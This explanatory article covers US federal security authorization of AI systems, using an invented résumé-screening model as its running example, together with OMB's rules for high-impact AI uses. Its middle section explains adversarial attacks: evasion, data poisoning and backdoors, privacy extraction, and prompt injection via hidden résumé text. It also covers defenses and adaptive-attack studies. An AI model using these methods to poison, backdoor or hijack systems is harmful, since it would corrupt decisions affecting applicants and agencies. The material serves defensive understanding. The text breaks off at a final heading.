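# Cybersecurity requirements for AI systems used by the US government

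## How federal agencies approve their computer systems, and what AI adds

A US federal agency may not run a computer system until a senior official has accepted the security risk in writing. This decision is called an authorization to operate (ATO). Systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) go through the same process as payroll databases and public websites. The process is older than most of the AI it now covers. The standard for rating a system's sensitivity dates from 2004, and the current edition of the main manual dates from December 2018.

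President Trump's executive order of September 29, 2026 directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The order, printed in full in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, leaves earlier regulations and contracts unchanged. It gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. The new name therefore doesn't change which systems any security rule covers. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition, and the old one applies until the president or Congress replaces it. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms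 on pages of the State and Energy Departments. Most of the rules in force predate the order and use "AI", as does the text that follows.

### Who has to follow which rules

The legal basis is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and assigns the writing of security standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, tells agencies how to carry out the law, mainly through Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016). The circular requires each agency's chief information officer to appoint a senior information security officer to run an agency-wide program, and an appendix sets minimum requirements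 for that program, according to *Agency IT Authorities OMB Guidance*, a digest of OMB's rules for agency technology chiefs.

A-130 also requires agencies to use the Risk Management Framework, the step-by-step method that ends in an ATO. The manual for it is NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018). NIST's Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) bind agencies directly once the Secretary of Commerce makes them mandatory. Its Special Publications (SP) are guidelines, which bind agencies only where another rule requires their use. A-130 requires the use of SP 800-37, and FIPS 200, a standard on minimum security requirements, requires the use of SP 800-53, the catalogue of safeguards. Agencies must therefore carry out the framework's tasks, apart from a few that NIST labels optional, but they have wide freedom in how they do so. State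 governments and companies may adopt the framework, but it doesn't require them to.

National security systems are those that agencies use for intelligence work, to command military forces or inside weapons, along with those that hold classified information. NIST's standards do not apply to these systems unless the officials in charge of them expressly agree. Agencies instead follow the instructions of the Committee on National Security Systems, chiefly CNSSI 1253. The two sets of rules differ less than this separation suggests, because the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies helped write NIST's framework. NIST presents the framework as a common foundation that should let one agency accept another's test results without repeating the tests.

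### The parts of an AI system

In an invented example, a civilian agency receives more job applications than its personnel staff can read. It hires a contractor to build a model that scores each résumé from 0 to 100. The staff then read the applications in order, starting with the highest score.

The contractor starts with training data, in this case several years of old résumés and the ratings hiring managers gave them. A training program goes through these examples many times, adjusting a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the scores it computes are close to the managers' ratings. The finished weights are saved in a file. Serving software loads the file, converts each new résumé (the input) into numbers, and computes a score (the output). The AI system consists of the weights, the serving software, the database behind them and the screens that staff use, so the model is only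 one component.

A programmer writing ordinary software to rank résumés might include a rule that adds five points for ten years of experience, and a reviewer could read that rule and object to it. In the trained model, any weight given to experience is spread across thousands or billions of numbers, so reviewers learn what the model does mostly by running it on examples. Each part of the AI system also gives attackers an opening that ordinary software lacks, such as doctored training data or a résumé worded to fool the model.

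The résumé screener is a predictive model, which returns a number or picks from a fixed set of categories. A language model generates text one fragment at a time, computing each fragment from all the text so far. An agency might use one to write a half-page summary of each applicant. The model receives the operator's instructions and the applicant's résumé in the same stream of text, with no firm barrier between them, so a sentence hidden in the résumé can act as an instruction. In an AI agent, software around the model carries out what the model's output calls for. The software might open a mailbox, look up a calendar or send a rejection letter, then pass the result back to the model for the next step. An error by the screener does harm only when a person relies on the score, but an agent may e-mail a mistaken rejection before anyone has reviewed it.

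### The seven steps

The framework has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Agencies usually take them in that order the first time and may return to any of them later. NIST calls the method "technology neutral", meaning that a new kind of system needs different safeguards and tests but not a new process. Its examples include cloud services, weapons and mobile devices, but not AI. The résumé screener shows where the claim holds for AI and where it is harder to defend.

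In the prepare step, the agency assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate, and lists its common controls, which are safeguards that one office runs for many systems, such as guards at the door of a data center. A new system can inherit these controls instead of building its own. The agency also draws the authorization boundary around the components that one ATO will cover. FedRAMP, the federal program that vets cloud services, quotes A-130, which defines the boundary as every component the official is to authorize, except connected systems that have their own authorizations. NIST warns that too wide a boundary makes the analysis unmanageable, and too narrow a boundary leaves the agency with more systems to manage separately.

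For the résumé screener, the boundary includes the web form, the database, the serving software and the file of weights. It excludes the agency's sign-on service and the cloud provider's data center, because each has its own authorization. It also excludes the contractor's computers, where the model was trained. Excluding them is natural but somewhat awkward, because the training determined how the model scores people, and the contractor may have wiped those computers by the time anyone reviews the system. The agency can learn about the training only from what the contractor is willing or obliged to show.

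In the categorize step, an agency rates how much harm a security failure would cause. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199, the agency rates every type of information in the system for three kinds of loss: confidentiality (someone sees the information who should not), integrity (someone alters it) and availability (people who need it cannot get it). A low rating means the loss would have a limited adverse effect on the agency or on individuals, a moderate rating means a serious effect, and a high rating means a severe or catastrophic one.

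| Information in the résumé screener | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés and contact details | moderate | moderate | low |
| Scores and rankings | moderate | moderate | low |
| Model weights | moderate | moderate | low |
| Public job announcements | not applicable | low | low |
| Whole system | moderate | moderate | low |

A leak of thousands of home addresses and work histories would do the applicants serious harm. Altered scores would lead the agency to reject qualified applicants and hire the wrong people. An outage would do less harm, because staff can read applications by hand for a week. A reviewer of ordinary software would not expect the row for the weights. Anyone who changes the weights changes every score at once, and because the weights are derived from real résumés, a determined attacker can sometimes use them to recover parts of those résumés.

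The bottom row shows the highest rating in each column. Under FIPS 200, a civilian system's overall rating is the highest of these three, a rule known as the high-water mark. The screener's ratings are moderate, moderate and low, so it is a moderate-impact system. A national security system would keep its three ratings separate under CNSSI 1253. Because the applicants' details are personal information, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the rating before the authorizing official does.

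All of these ratings measure the harm a security breach would cause. If a hiring model faithfully reproduces the bias of past hiring managers, the ratings don't change, because no one has stolen, altered or blocked anything. The separate review that some uses of AI must pass covers harms like this.

In the select step, the agency uses the impact rating to choose security controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue of numbered safeguards grouped into families. RA-5, for instance, is the vulnerability scanning control in the risk assessment family. Numbers in parentheses mark enhancements, which strengthen a basic control. NIST still revises the catalogue, and a release completed on August 27, 2025 added one control, SA-24, and two enhancements.

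Agencies apply only part of the catalogue. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), SP 800-53B, provides a starting set of controls for each of the three impact levels and another for privacy. The 2025 release left these baselines unchanged. The screener begins with the moderate set, which the agency then tailors by removing controls that don't apply, replacing impractical ones, adding some where the risk is unusual, and filling in values that NIST leaves open, such as how often the scans under RA-5 must run. An overlay is a set of controls already tailored for a whole class of systems, and NIST keeps a public repository of them. Overlays are an obvious way to adapt the controls to AI, and NIST has begun to use them for this. For a very specialized system, such as a medical device, the agency may skip the baseline and assemble its own set of controls. Either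 way, the agency records its choices in a security plan, which the authorizing official must approve.

In the implement step, engineers put the controls in place and update the plan to match what they built. NIST asks that the description of a control include, where appropriate, the planned inputs, expected behavior and expected outputs. This is easy for a login page, which should refuse a wrong password. No one can write an equivalent description for the model, because applicants can submit anything and the correct score for a résumé is partly a matter of opinion. The agency can document the software around the model to the usual standard, and it can state a target for the model itself, such as an error rate on a test set.

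Assessors then check whether each control is in place, works as intended and has the effect it should, and record their findings in an assessment report. If the engineers fix something on the spot, the assessors retest it and add the new result, but the original finding stays in the report. The system owner may attach a rebuttal, but this doesn't change the finding either.

Weaknesses that remain go into the plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which lists the work still to do, the resources it needs and the dates for finishing it. If the assessors of the résumé screener find that the system deletes its logs after 30 days when the plan calls for 90, the fix can go into the POA&M with an owner and a date. They may also find that an applicant can climb the ranking by adding invisible keywords to a résumé. The contractor can retrain the model to reduce the effect, but no one can reliably say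 when the weakness will be gone. The authorizing official may accept such a weakness as residual risk. Under NIST's rules, an accepted weakness needs no POA&M entry, though it stays in the assessment report. An AI system's POA&M may therefore omit its most persistent weakness.

In the authorize step, a senior manager called the authorizing official receives a package containing the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, the plan of action and milestones (POA&M) and an executive summary. The official is accountable for the result. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the two large public health insurance programs, gives this role to its chief information officer. Staff can analyze the package on the official's behalf, but the official cannot delegate the decision to accept the risk.

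The official may deny authorization, or grant it with terms and conditions and an expiry date. For the résumé screener, a sensible condition would be that staff also read a random sample of low-scoring résumés every month to catch applicants the model underrates. If another organization has already authorized a system, an agency can review the existing package and issue an authorization to use. Agencies commonly use this route for cloud services, and so for many commercial models. When a supplier runs some of the controls, NIST makes the agency responsible for ensuring that the supplier provides the information needed for the decision. This is harder with a model than with a server because the supplier may regard its training data and weights as trade secrets.

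An ATO is a judgment about a system at one point in time, so in the monitor step the agency tracks changes to the system's hardware, software, staff and operating environment. It also repeats some assessments on a schedule and keeps the plan, reports and POA&M up to date. If the monitoring is good enough, the official may drop the expiry date and move the system to ongoing authorization, reviewing current data at set intervals to decide whether the risk is still acceptable.

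NIST cautions that changes made by outside providers can be hard to detect, and changes to a model are especially so. The contractor might retrain the screener on last year's applications and deliver a file with the same name and format. The serving software would load it without an error and a vulnerability scan would show no difference, but a few hundred applicants would change places in the ranking. The screener can also become less accurate while the file stays the same. If applicants begin to write their résumés with chatbots, for example, scores that once tracked the managers' ratings can stop matching them. The framework allows an agency to return to any earlier step when a system's risk or function changes, and the agency decides whether a new set of weights counts as such a change.

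## Attacks on machine-learning components

An attacker who wants to change the résumé screener's rankings can steal an administrator's password and edit the database, as with any other system. The attacker can also target the model by slipping misleading examples into its training data or submitting a résumé written to fool it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2e2025), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks on models but not conventional cyberattacks such as password theft. Their taxonomy is voluntary guidance, but it matters for the federal process because, on the page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), the project that adapts the control catalogue to AI, NIST lists it as the only directly related publication.

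On November 9, 2026, NIST released a draft of a new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026). The draft focuses on attacks on AI agents, and NIST is taking comments on it until December 18 (NIST, 2026). The 2025 edition is still the final version.

The taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker controls and by which security objective fails. The objectives are nearly the same as those in FIPS 199, except that "privacy" replaces confidentiality and covers secrets about the model as well as about people. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy adds the objective of preventing misuse, which FIPS 199 does not rate. This objective fails when a user gets around the operator's restrictions on what the model may produce.

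| Attack | What the attacker must control | What happens | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input to the trained model | A small change to the input produces a wrong output | Integrity |
| Availability poisoning | Part of the training data | The model gets worse on all inputs | Availability |
| Targeted poisoning | Part of the training data | The model gets a few chosen inputs wrong | Integrity |
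| Backdoor poisoning | Part of the training data, and later an input | The model gives the attacker's answer whenever a chosen trigger appears | Integrity |
| Model poisoning | The weights or the training code | Any of the poisoning effects above | Integrity or availability |
| Membership inference | Queries to the model | The attacker learns whether a record was in the training data | Confidentiality |
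| Data extraction | Queries to the model | The attacker recovers training records | Confidentiality |
| Model extraction | Queries to the model | The attacker copies some or all of the model | Confidentiality |
| Direct prompt injection | The attacker's own messages to a language model | The model departs from its operator's instructions | Any of the three, or misuse limits |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document or web page the model will read | The model follows a stranger's instructions | Any of the three |

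### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. If f is the model, x the original input and δ the change, the attack succeeds when f(x + δ) differs from f(x) and the size of δ stays within a bound r. The bound is meant to ensure that the input is still what it was, as a stop sign with a few stickers on it is still a stop sign to a driver. Researchers measure the size of δ in several ways, including the largest change to any one feature, the length of δ as a vector, and the number of features changed.

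The effect of small input changes is easiest to calculate for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cutoff. Suppose there are 1,000 features, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may shift each feature by at most 0.05. Shifting one feature moves the score by only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. But if the attacker raises every feature with a positive weight and lowers every feature with a negative one, all the effects add up, and the score moves by 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5. The attacker can therefore push any input that scored within 0.5 of the cutoff to the other side.

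If the same shifts had random signs, most of them would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.016. A model can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise. The largest possible change in the score is r times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it tends to grow with the number of features, and a photograph has hundreds of thousands.

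Researchers demonstrated evasion attacks on linear spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two teams independently found an effective way to mount them on neural networks. A neural network has no single weight per feature, but an attacker who has the network's weights can compute how quickly its output changes as each feature changes. An attacker without the weights can estimate these rates by querying the model, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that, since an input that fools one model often fools others trained for the same task.

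Suppose a linear résumé screener has 1,000 features, each recording whether a résumé contains a particular word. An applicant can't shift one of these features by 0.05, but can add words to the résumé. If each added word has a weight of 0.01, adding 50 of them raises the score by 0.5. The applicant needs to control only the résumé. Applicants don't see their scores, so they can't find the best words by trial and error, but they can guess them fairly well from the job announcement.

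The taxonomy counts the attack as an integrity violation because someone deliberately made the system work against its purpose, even though no stored record or weight was altered and a check for tampered files would find nothing.

In practice, attackers mostly use crude methods. ID.me, a face-recognition service that several state workforce agencies used to verify identity, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, when people were claiming pandemic unemployment benefits. The people making these attempts wore masks or held up deepfakes or pictures of other people. Researchers studying a commercial detector of phishing pages looked through 4,600 pages that it had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had disguised by cropping, masking or blurring images. These methods require no mathematics, so keeping a model's weights secret gives an agency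 little protection against them.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning attacks happen during training. The crudest kind adds enough bad examples to lower the model's overall accuracy, which the developer will usually notice. Targeted and backdoor poisoning are harder to catch because the model still performs normally on almost every input.

Suppose the contractor retrains the screener each year on the latest applications and the ratings that hiring managers gave them. An insider at the contractor could add an odd phrase to a few hundred résumés and raise their ratings. The model would learn to associate the phrase with a high score, and anyone who later used it would rank higher. The contractor's accuracy test would not detect this, because no résumé in the test set contains the phrase. Applicants can also put text into future training data, but they don't control the managers' ratings.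 The taxonomy calls this the clean-label setting. Attacks are still possible in this setting, but they typically need more poisoned examples.

In a linear screener, a reviewer could find such a backdoor by sorting the weights and looking for meaningless phrases with large ones. A neural network has no such list of weights for individual phrases. Work that Vassilev and colleagues cite shows that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor can't be told apart from a natural pattern in the data. Other researchers have constructed provably undetectable backdoors, though it is unclear whether these would be practical.

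Real cases of poisoning are rarer than cases of evasion because the attacker needs a way to influence the model's training. The known cases involve models that kept learning from input sent by the public. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than 24 hours after it began learning from Twitter users. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of e-mails meant to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. A screening model that learns from each year's applicants is vulnerable in the same way, though poisoning it would take longer.

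Attackers have more opportunities to tamper with the training data of language models, because developers collect the text from all over the internet. Some datasets are just lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change its content. Agencies and their contractors also often start from a model that someone else trained. Researchers have shown that a backdoor in such a model can survive further training on the new owner's data and additional safety training.

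### Privacy attacks

Membership inference works because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones. The attacker submits a record, measures the model's error on it, and guesses that it was in the training data if the error falls below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. To attack the screener this way, the attacker would need a person's résumé and a guess at the manager's rating. A successful attack would reveal that the person once applied to the agency, which might interest a current employer.

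Data extraction attacks recover records from a model's training data. Language models memorize some of their training text, and larger ones tend to memorize more. In some tests, models revealed information such as e-mail addresses at rates above 8 percent, although they sometimes attached it to the wrong person. Theoretical work suggests that some memorization is necessary for the best accuracy, so developers can't simply prevent it.

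A model extraction attack tries to copy a model. A linear classifier with 1,000 weights and a cutoff has 1,001 unknowns, so someone who can submit 1,001 suitably different inputs and see the exact scores can solve for all of them. Rounding the scores makes this harder. Queries alone cannot, in general, produce an exact copy of a neural network, but partial theft is practical. Researchers recovered one layer from each of several commercial language models, up to some mathematical ambiguity, through the public interface. Extraction is often a step toward another attack, since an attacker who has a copy can use it to develop evasion attacks at leisure.

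These attacks are a modest risk for a system like the screener while only the agency's staff can query it. The risk grows if the agency adds a public interface or the model's weights leak.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model reads instructions and data in a single stream. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user whose input leads the model to disregard the operator's instructions. A jailbreak is a direct prompt injection meant to bypass restrictions on harmful output. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model will read later, without interacting with the system directly.

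If an agency uses a language model to summarize job applications, a résumé can contain a hidden instruction to describe the applicant as outstanding. The victim is the personnel specialist who asked for the summary, who sees the praise but not the instruction. Planted instructions can also make a model leave out certain sources, do pointless work, or send private information to the attacker. The damage is greatest when the model can use tools, because the attacker can then hijack them.

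### The catalogue of attacker techniques

Vassilev and colleagues draw mainly on the research literature. For attacks on deployed systems, security teams use MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, modeled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of conventional attacks. According to the *ATLAS Fact Sheet*, the entries come from real attacks and realistic demonstrations by security groups.

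Version 2026.07 groups the techniques under 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims at different points in a campaign, such as reconnaissance, gaining access to the model, preparing the attack and causing the final harm. This order helps an assessor see where an attack could be interrupted. An attacker might read the contractor's technical blog to learn how the screener works, then collect public résumés, train a stand-in model on them and use it to draft a résumé. The agency can do something about the blog, but once the attacker has a stand-in model, the agency can't see the computer where the work continues.

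MITRE ATLAS labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, and only "realized" means that someone has used it in an actual attack. Acquiring public AI materials is labeled realized, but its narrower form of collecting public datasets is labeled demonstrated, and mining journal articles for a victim's methods is labeled feasible. Citing a technique's ATLAS number in a threat assessment therefore does not show that anyone has used it in an actual attack.

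### What the defenses guarantee

Adversarial training is the most direct defense against evasion. At each step, the training program searches for the change within the bound r that most increases the current model's error, then adjusts the weights to get the altered input right. The resulting model resists attacks like those it trained on, but is not guaranteed to resist others. Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because every step includes an attack, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

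Certified robustness methods prove that no permitted change to a particular input can alter the model's answer. For the linear classifier, this holds for an input that scores 0.7 above the cutoff, because permitted changes can shift the score by at most 0.5. For large neural networks, developers can use randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many copies of the input with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most common answer. With two possible answers, no change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

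If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, the certified length is 0.64. The change in the linear example has a length of 0.05 × √1,000, or about 1.58, so this certificate would not cover it. Covering it at the same noise level would take a p of about 0.999. More noise increases the certified length but makes the model less accurate, and each prediction requires running the model many times. The proof covers only small numerical shifts, so it is of little use against an applicant who adds words. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that no input within a range changes the answer, doesn't yet scale to large models.

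Differential privacy protects the people in the training data. A training method satisfies it with parameter ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, and an attacker who starts with even odds on whether someone was in the data can be right at most 73 percent of the time. Such strong protection makes models less accurate, so developers often choose a much larger ε. The Census Bureau used 19.61 for the 2020 census, which makes the factor about 330 million. At that level the formal guarantee rules out almost nothing, although the actual leakage may be far smaller than the guarantee allows. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring the leakage, for example by planting artificial records in the training data and checking whether they can be detected in the model's output. Even a small ε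 does not stop model extraction, because differential privacy protects only the training records.

Data provenance means keeping a record of where training data came from and who changed it. A publisher can post a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and a developer can check that the download matches it. A match proves that the data hasn't changed since the publisher made the hash, but not that the data was clean to begin with. For example, a poisoned résumé from a real applicant would still have an accurate provenance record. Developers can also screen the data for odd examples, which works best when the attacker has poisoned a lot of it.

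Filters inspect the text entering or leaving a model. Many filters are models, so attackers can fool them too, sometimes with the same input that fools the model they protect. A fixed rule in ordinary code is more dependable, but it only works if someone can specify in advance what it should block.

### Defenses against attackers who adapt

Tests of a defense often give very different results depending on whether they use a fixed list of known attacks or an attacker who sees what fails and tries something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defenses' designers had reported that almost no attempts succeeded, but attackers who adapted succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind,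 who had no obvious interest in making language models look weak.

The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared both kinds of test on a small open model. Averaged across the defenses, the highest attack success rate was 21.7 percent with fixed attacks and about double that, 41.8 percent, with adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks reached a 50 percent success rate against some defenses that had looked strongest against the fixed attacks.

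*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive setups by hiding secrets in a model's instructions and running more than 20,000 attacks. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the researchers knew exactly which secrets the filter should look for. A filter of this kind can't recognize an undeservedly favorable summary of a résumé, because there is no known text to search for.

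Models have become better at resisting prompt injection since 2025. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that fixed attacks no longer work on leading models and that attacks collected from a public contest succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Their own automated attacker still reliably got models to follow planted instructions, including models that do well against the contest's attacks, and it succeeded more often when a more capable model ran it. They tested Gemini without the protections that Google normally places around it, and the planted instructions called for harmless actions. The tests therefore reveal little about the risk from a complete product, but they show that a model's resistance to existing attacks is weak evidence that it will resist new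 ones.

### Why retraining is not a patch

When someone finds a flaw in ordinary software, programmers can usually trace it to particular lines, rewrite them and release a patch. A scanner can then confirm that each computer has the new version. The linear classifier has no faulty weight to fix, because each weight carries a little real information about the input and the weakness comes from adding up all 1,000. Setting them all to zero would remove the weakness but make the classifier useless.

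The contractor can retrain the model on known attacks, which changes the weights and makes those attacks less likely to work. Each time, it is uncertain whether the retraining will also help against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any nonzero probability of some behavior, there are prompts that will trigger it, so training that makes the behavior rare doesn't make it impossible. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

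Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Vassilev and colleagues trace both attacks to the mixing of instructions with data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but current language models have no separate channel that would allow the same fix.

Ordinary fixes can solve parts of the problem. If applicants hide keywords in white type, the contractor can change the software to discard invisible text before the model sees it. That patch will work, but applicants can then put the same keywords in black type. For weaknesses that such patches don't fix, Vassilev and colleagues suggest designing the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce malicious output. The agency would therefore limit what the model can access and continue the monthly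 check of low-scoring résumés.

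## Two approvals: one for the system, one for the use of AI

An ATO records that the agency accepts the security risk of running the résumé screener. The agency decides separately whether a model should rank job applicants at all, and with what safeguards. Civilian agencies make this decision under OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). OMB states in one footnote that the process for accepting the risk of an AI use is separate from system authorization and does not supersede it, and in another that AI systems still need an ATO. The screener may therefore need both approvals.

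Different people may give the two approvals, because M-25-21 tells agency heads to let trained officials accept the risk of an AI use "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably officials accountable for the program's results. At the screener's agency, the chief information officer might sign the ATO and the head of the hiring office might approve the use of AI. A chief AI officer oversees the process for approving AI uses, keeps the agency's inventory of them and decides on exceptions.

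### What the second process covers

M-25-21 applies only to the functions of a system that rely on AI. In the screener, it applies to the scoring, while only the ATO covers the web form and the database. OMB sets no minimum complexity for a model, so M-25-21 covers a linear screener with 1,000 weights as well as a large language model. It doesn't cover software that only follows rules people wrote, or research that isn't meant to produce an application for the agency.

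AI that is part of a national security system is also outside M-25-21, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from its rules for high-impact AI. The Defense Department has no such blanket exemption. For example, M-25-21 covers a Defense résumé screener that isn't part of a national security system, although the department doesn't have to list its individual uses of AI in an inventory. In June 2026, President Trump issued a separate directive to national security agencies that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and better protection of the most advanced models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

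M-25-21 replaced a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration and was still the controlling policy in late August 2026. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, confirmed this in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), which cites no amendment. OMB has also issued a memorandum on "unbiased AI", but it concerns what agencies must ask of vendors when they buy language models (Collins, *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, 2026).

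### How an agency decides that a use is high-impact

The strictest rules apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. These include effects on civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, and access to jobs, housing, credit and government services.

The term "high-impact" is easy to confuse with the impact levels of FIPS 199, which measure the harm a security breach would do. In M-25-21, the term concerns the decisions an agency makes when the system is working. The résumé screener is a moderate-impact system under FIPS 199 and most likely a high-impact use of AI under M-25-21.

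OMB lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who gets federal benefits, controlling access to government buildings, and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each such decision.

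OMB states that a use of AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so a use may qualify even if a person makes the final decision. But OMB also acknowledges that AI can play a part in one of the listed activities without being a principal basis for the decision, and it doesn't define "principal basis". Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the 2024 memorandum also used the phrase. Friedler contributed to that memorandum while working in the Biden White House.

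### The seven practices and the exceptions

An agency must carry out seven minimum practices for each high-impact use.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Résumé-screening example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Test the AI and plan how to reduce its risks | Compare scores with managers' ratings on résumés the model hasn't seen |
| AI impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights | Explain whose ratings the model learned from and whether they suit the job |
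| Ongoing monitoring | Look for harm to performance and security, and for changes in the AI or its setting | Repeat the comparison on each year's applicants |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output | Show personnel staff how often a score of 70 is wrong |
| Human oversight | Assign responsibility and, when practicable, provide a fail-safe | Go back to reading applications by hand if the scores look wrong |
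| Remedies or appeals | Offer a timely human review, when appropriate | Let a rejected applicant ask a person to look again |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Put a comment form on the application page |

The impact assessment is the closest equivalent to the authorization package. Someone inside the agency who had no part in developing the AI must review the assessment, and the official who will accept the risk receives the reviewer's comments before signing. The agency must also schedule reassessments and say what it will do after a significant modification, which OMB defines as a change that makes earlier evaluations misleading. New weights for the screener could well qualify.

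Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People who interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB does not cap the number of people in a pilot or how many months it can last. If the agency tried the screener on a single job opening, it could rank real applicants before completing an impact assessment, although it would still need an ATO.

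For anything beyond a pilot, the chief AI officer can waive a practice only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, and must recertify the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. If a high-impact use has no waiver and doesn't meet the practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

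### What agencies reported

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document the seven practices for their high-impact uses. The main public evidence of what they did is in their annual inventories, which leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. In the 2025 inventories, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI and labeled 445 of them high-impact (Brookings, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, 2026). The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, including a call-center voicebot and a tool that summarizes clinical data (Government Executive, 2026).

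Brookings found that agencies' inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation. A blank field doesn't prove that an agency skipped a test. Agencies began publishing the inventories in January, before the deadline, and some have since filled in gaps.

FedScoop contacted 28 agencies after the deadline passed and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, after retiring four others or moving them back to development. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed the independent review was not finished. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services neither answered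 nor posted updated inventories.

Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some systems. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records management system, and the Energy Department did it for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Waivers were very rare. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the chief AI officer had waived the independent review of a document-search tool. The Energy Department didn't class the tool as high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver.

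The rules make relabeling easier than seeking a waiver. An agency that relabels a use must write an explanation and publish a summary, and then none of the seven practices apply. A waiver removes only the practices it names, and the agency must justify it every year. In their 2025 inventories, agencies listed 110 uses that fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but that they judged not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings matched entries from 2024 and 2025 and found 32 uses that had lost their higher-risk label, nine of them in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. In the same matched set, however, 175 uses kept a high-risk label, so most agencies did not use the new definition to avoid the practices.

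Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventories for Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Friedler told FedScoop that officials could more easily answer whether AI was part of the decision-making process. That test would be clearer but would also cover many uses in which the AI has little influence, such as a tool that sorts applications by date.

### What the testing rule asks for

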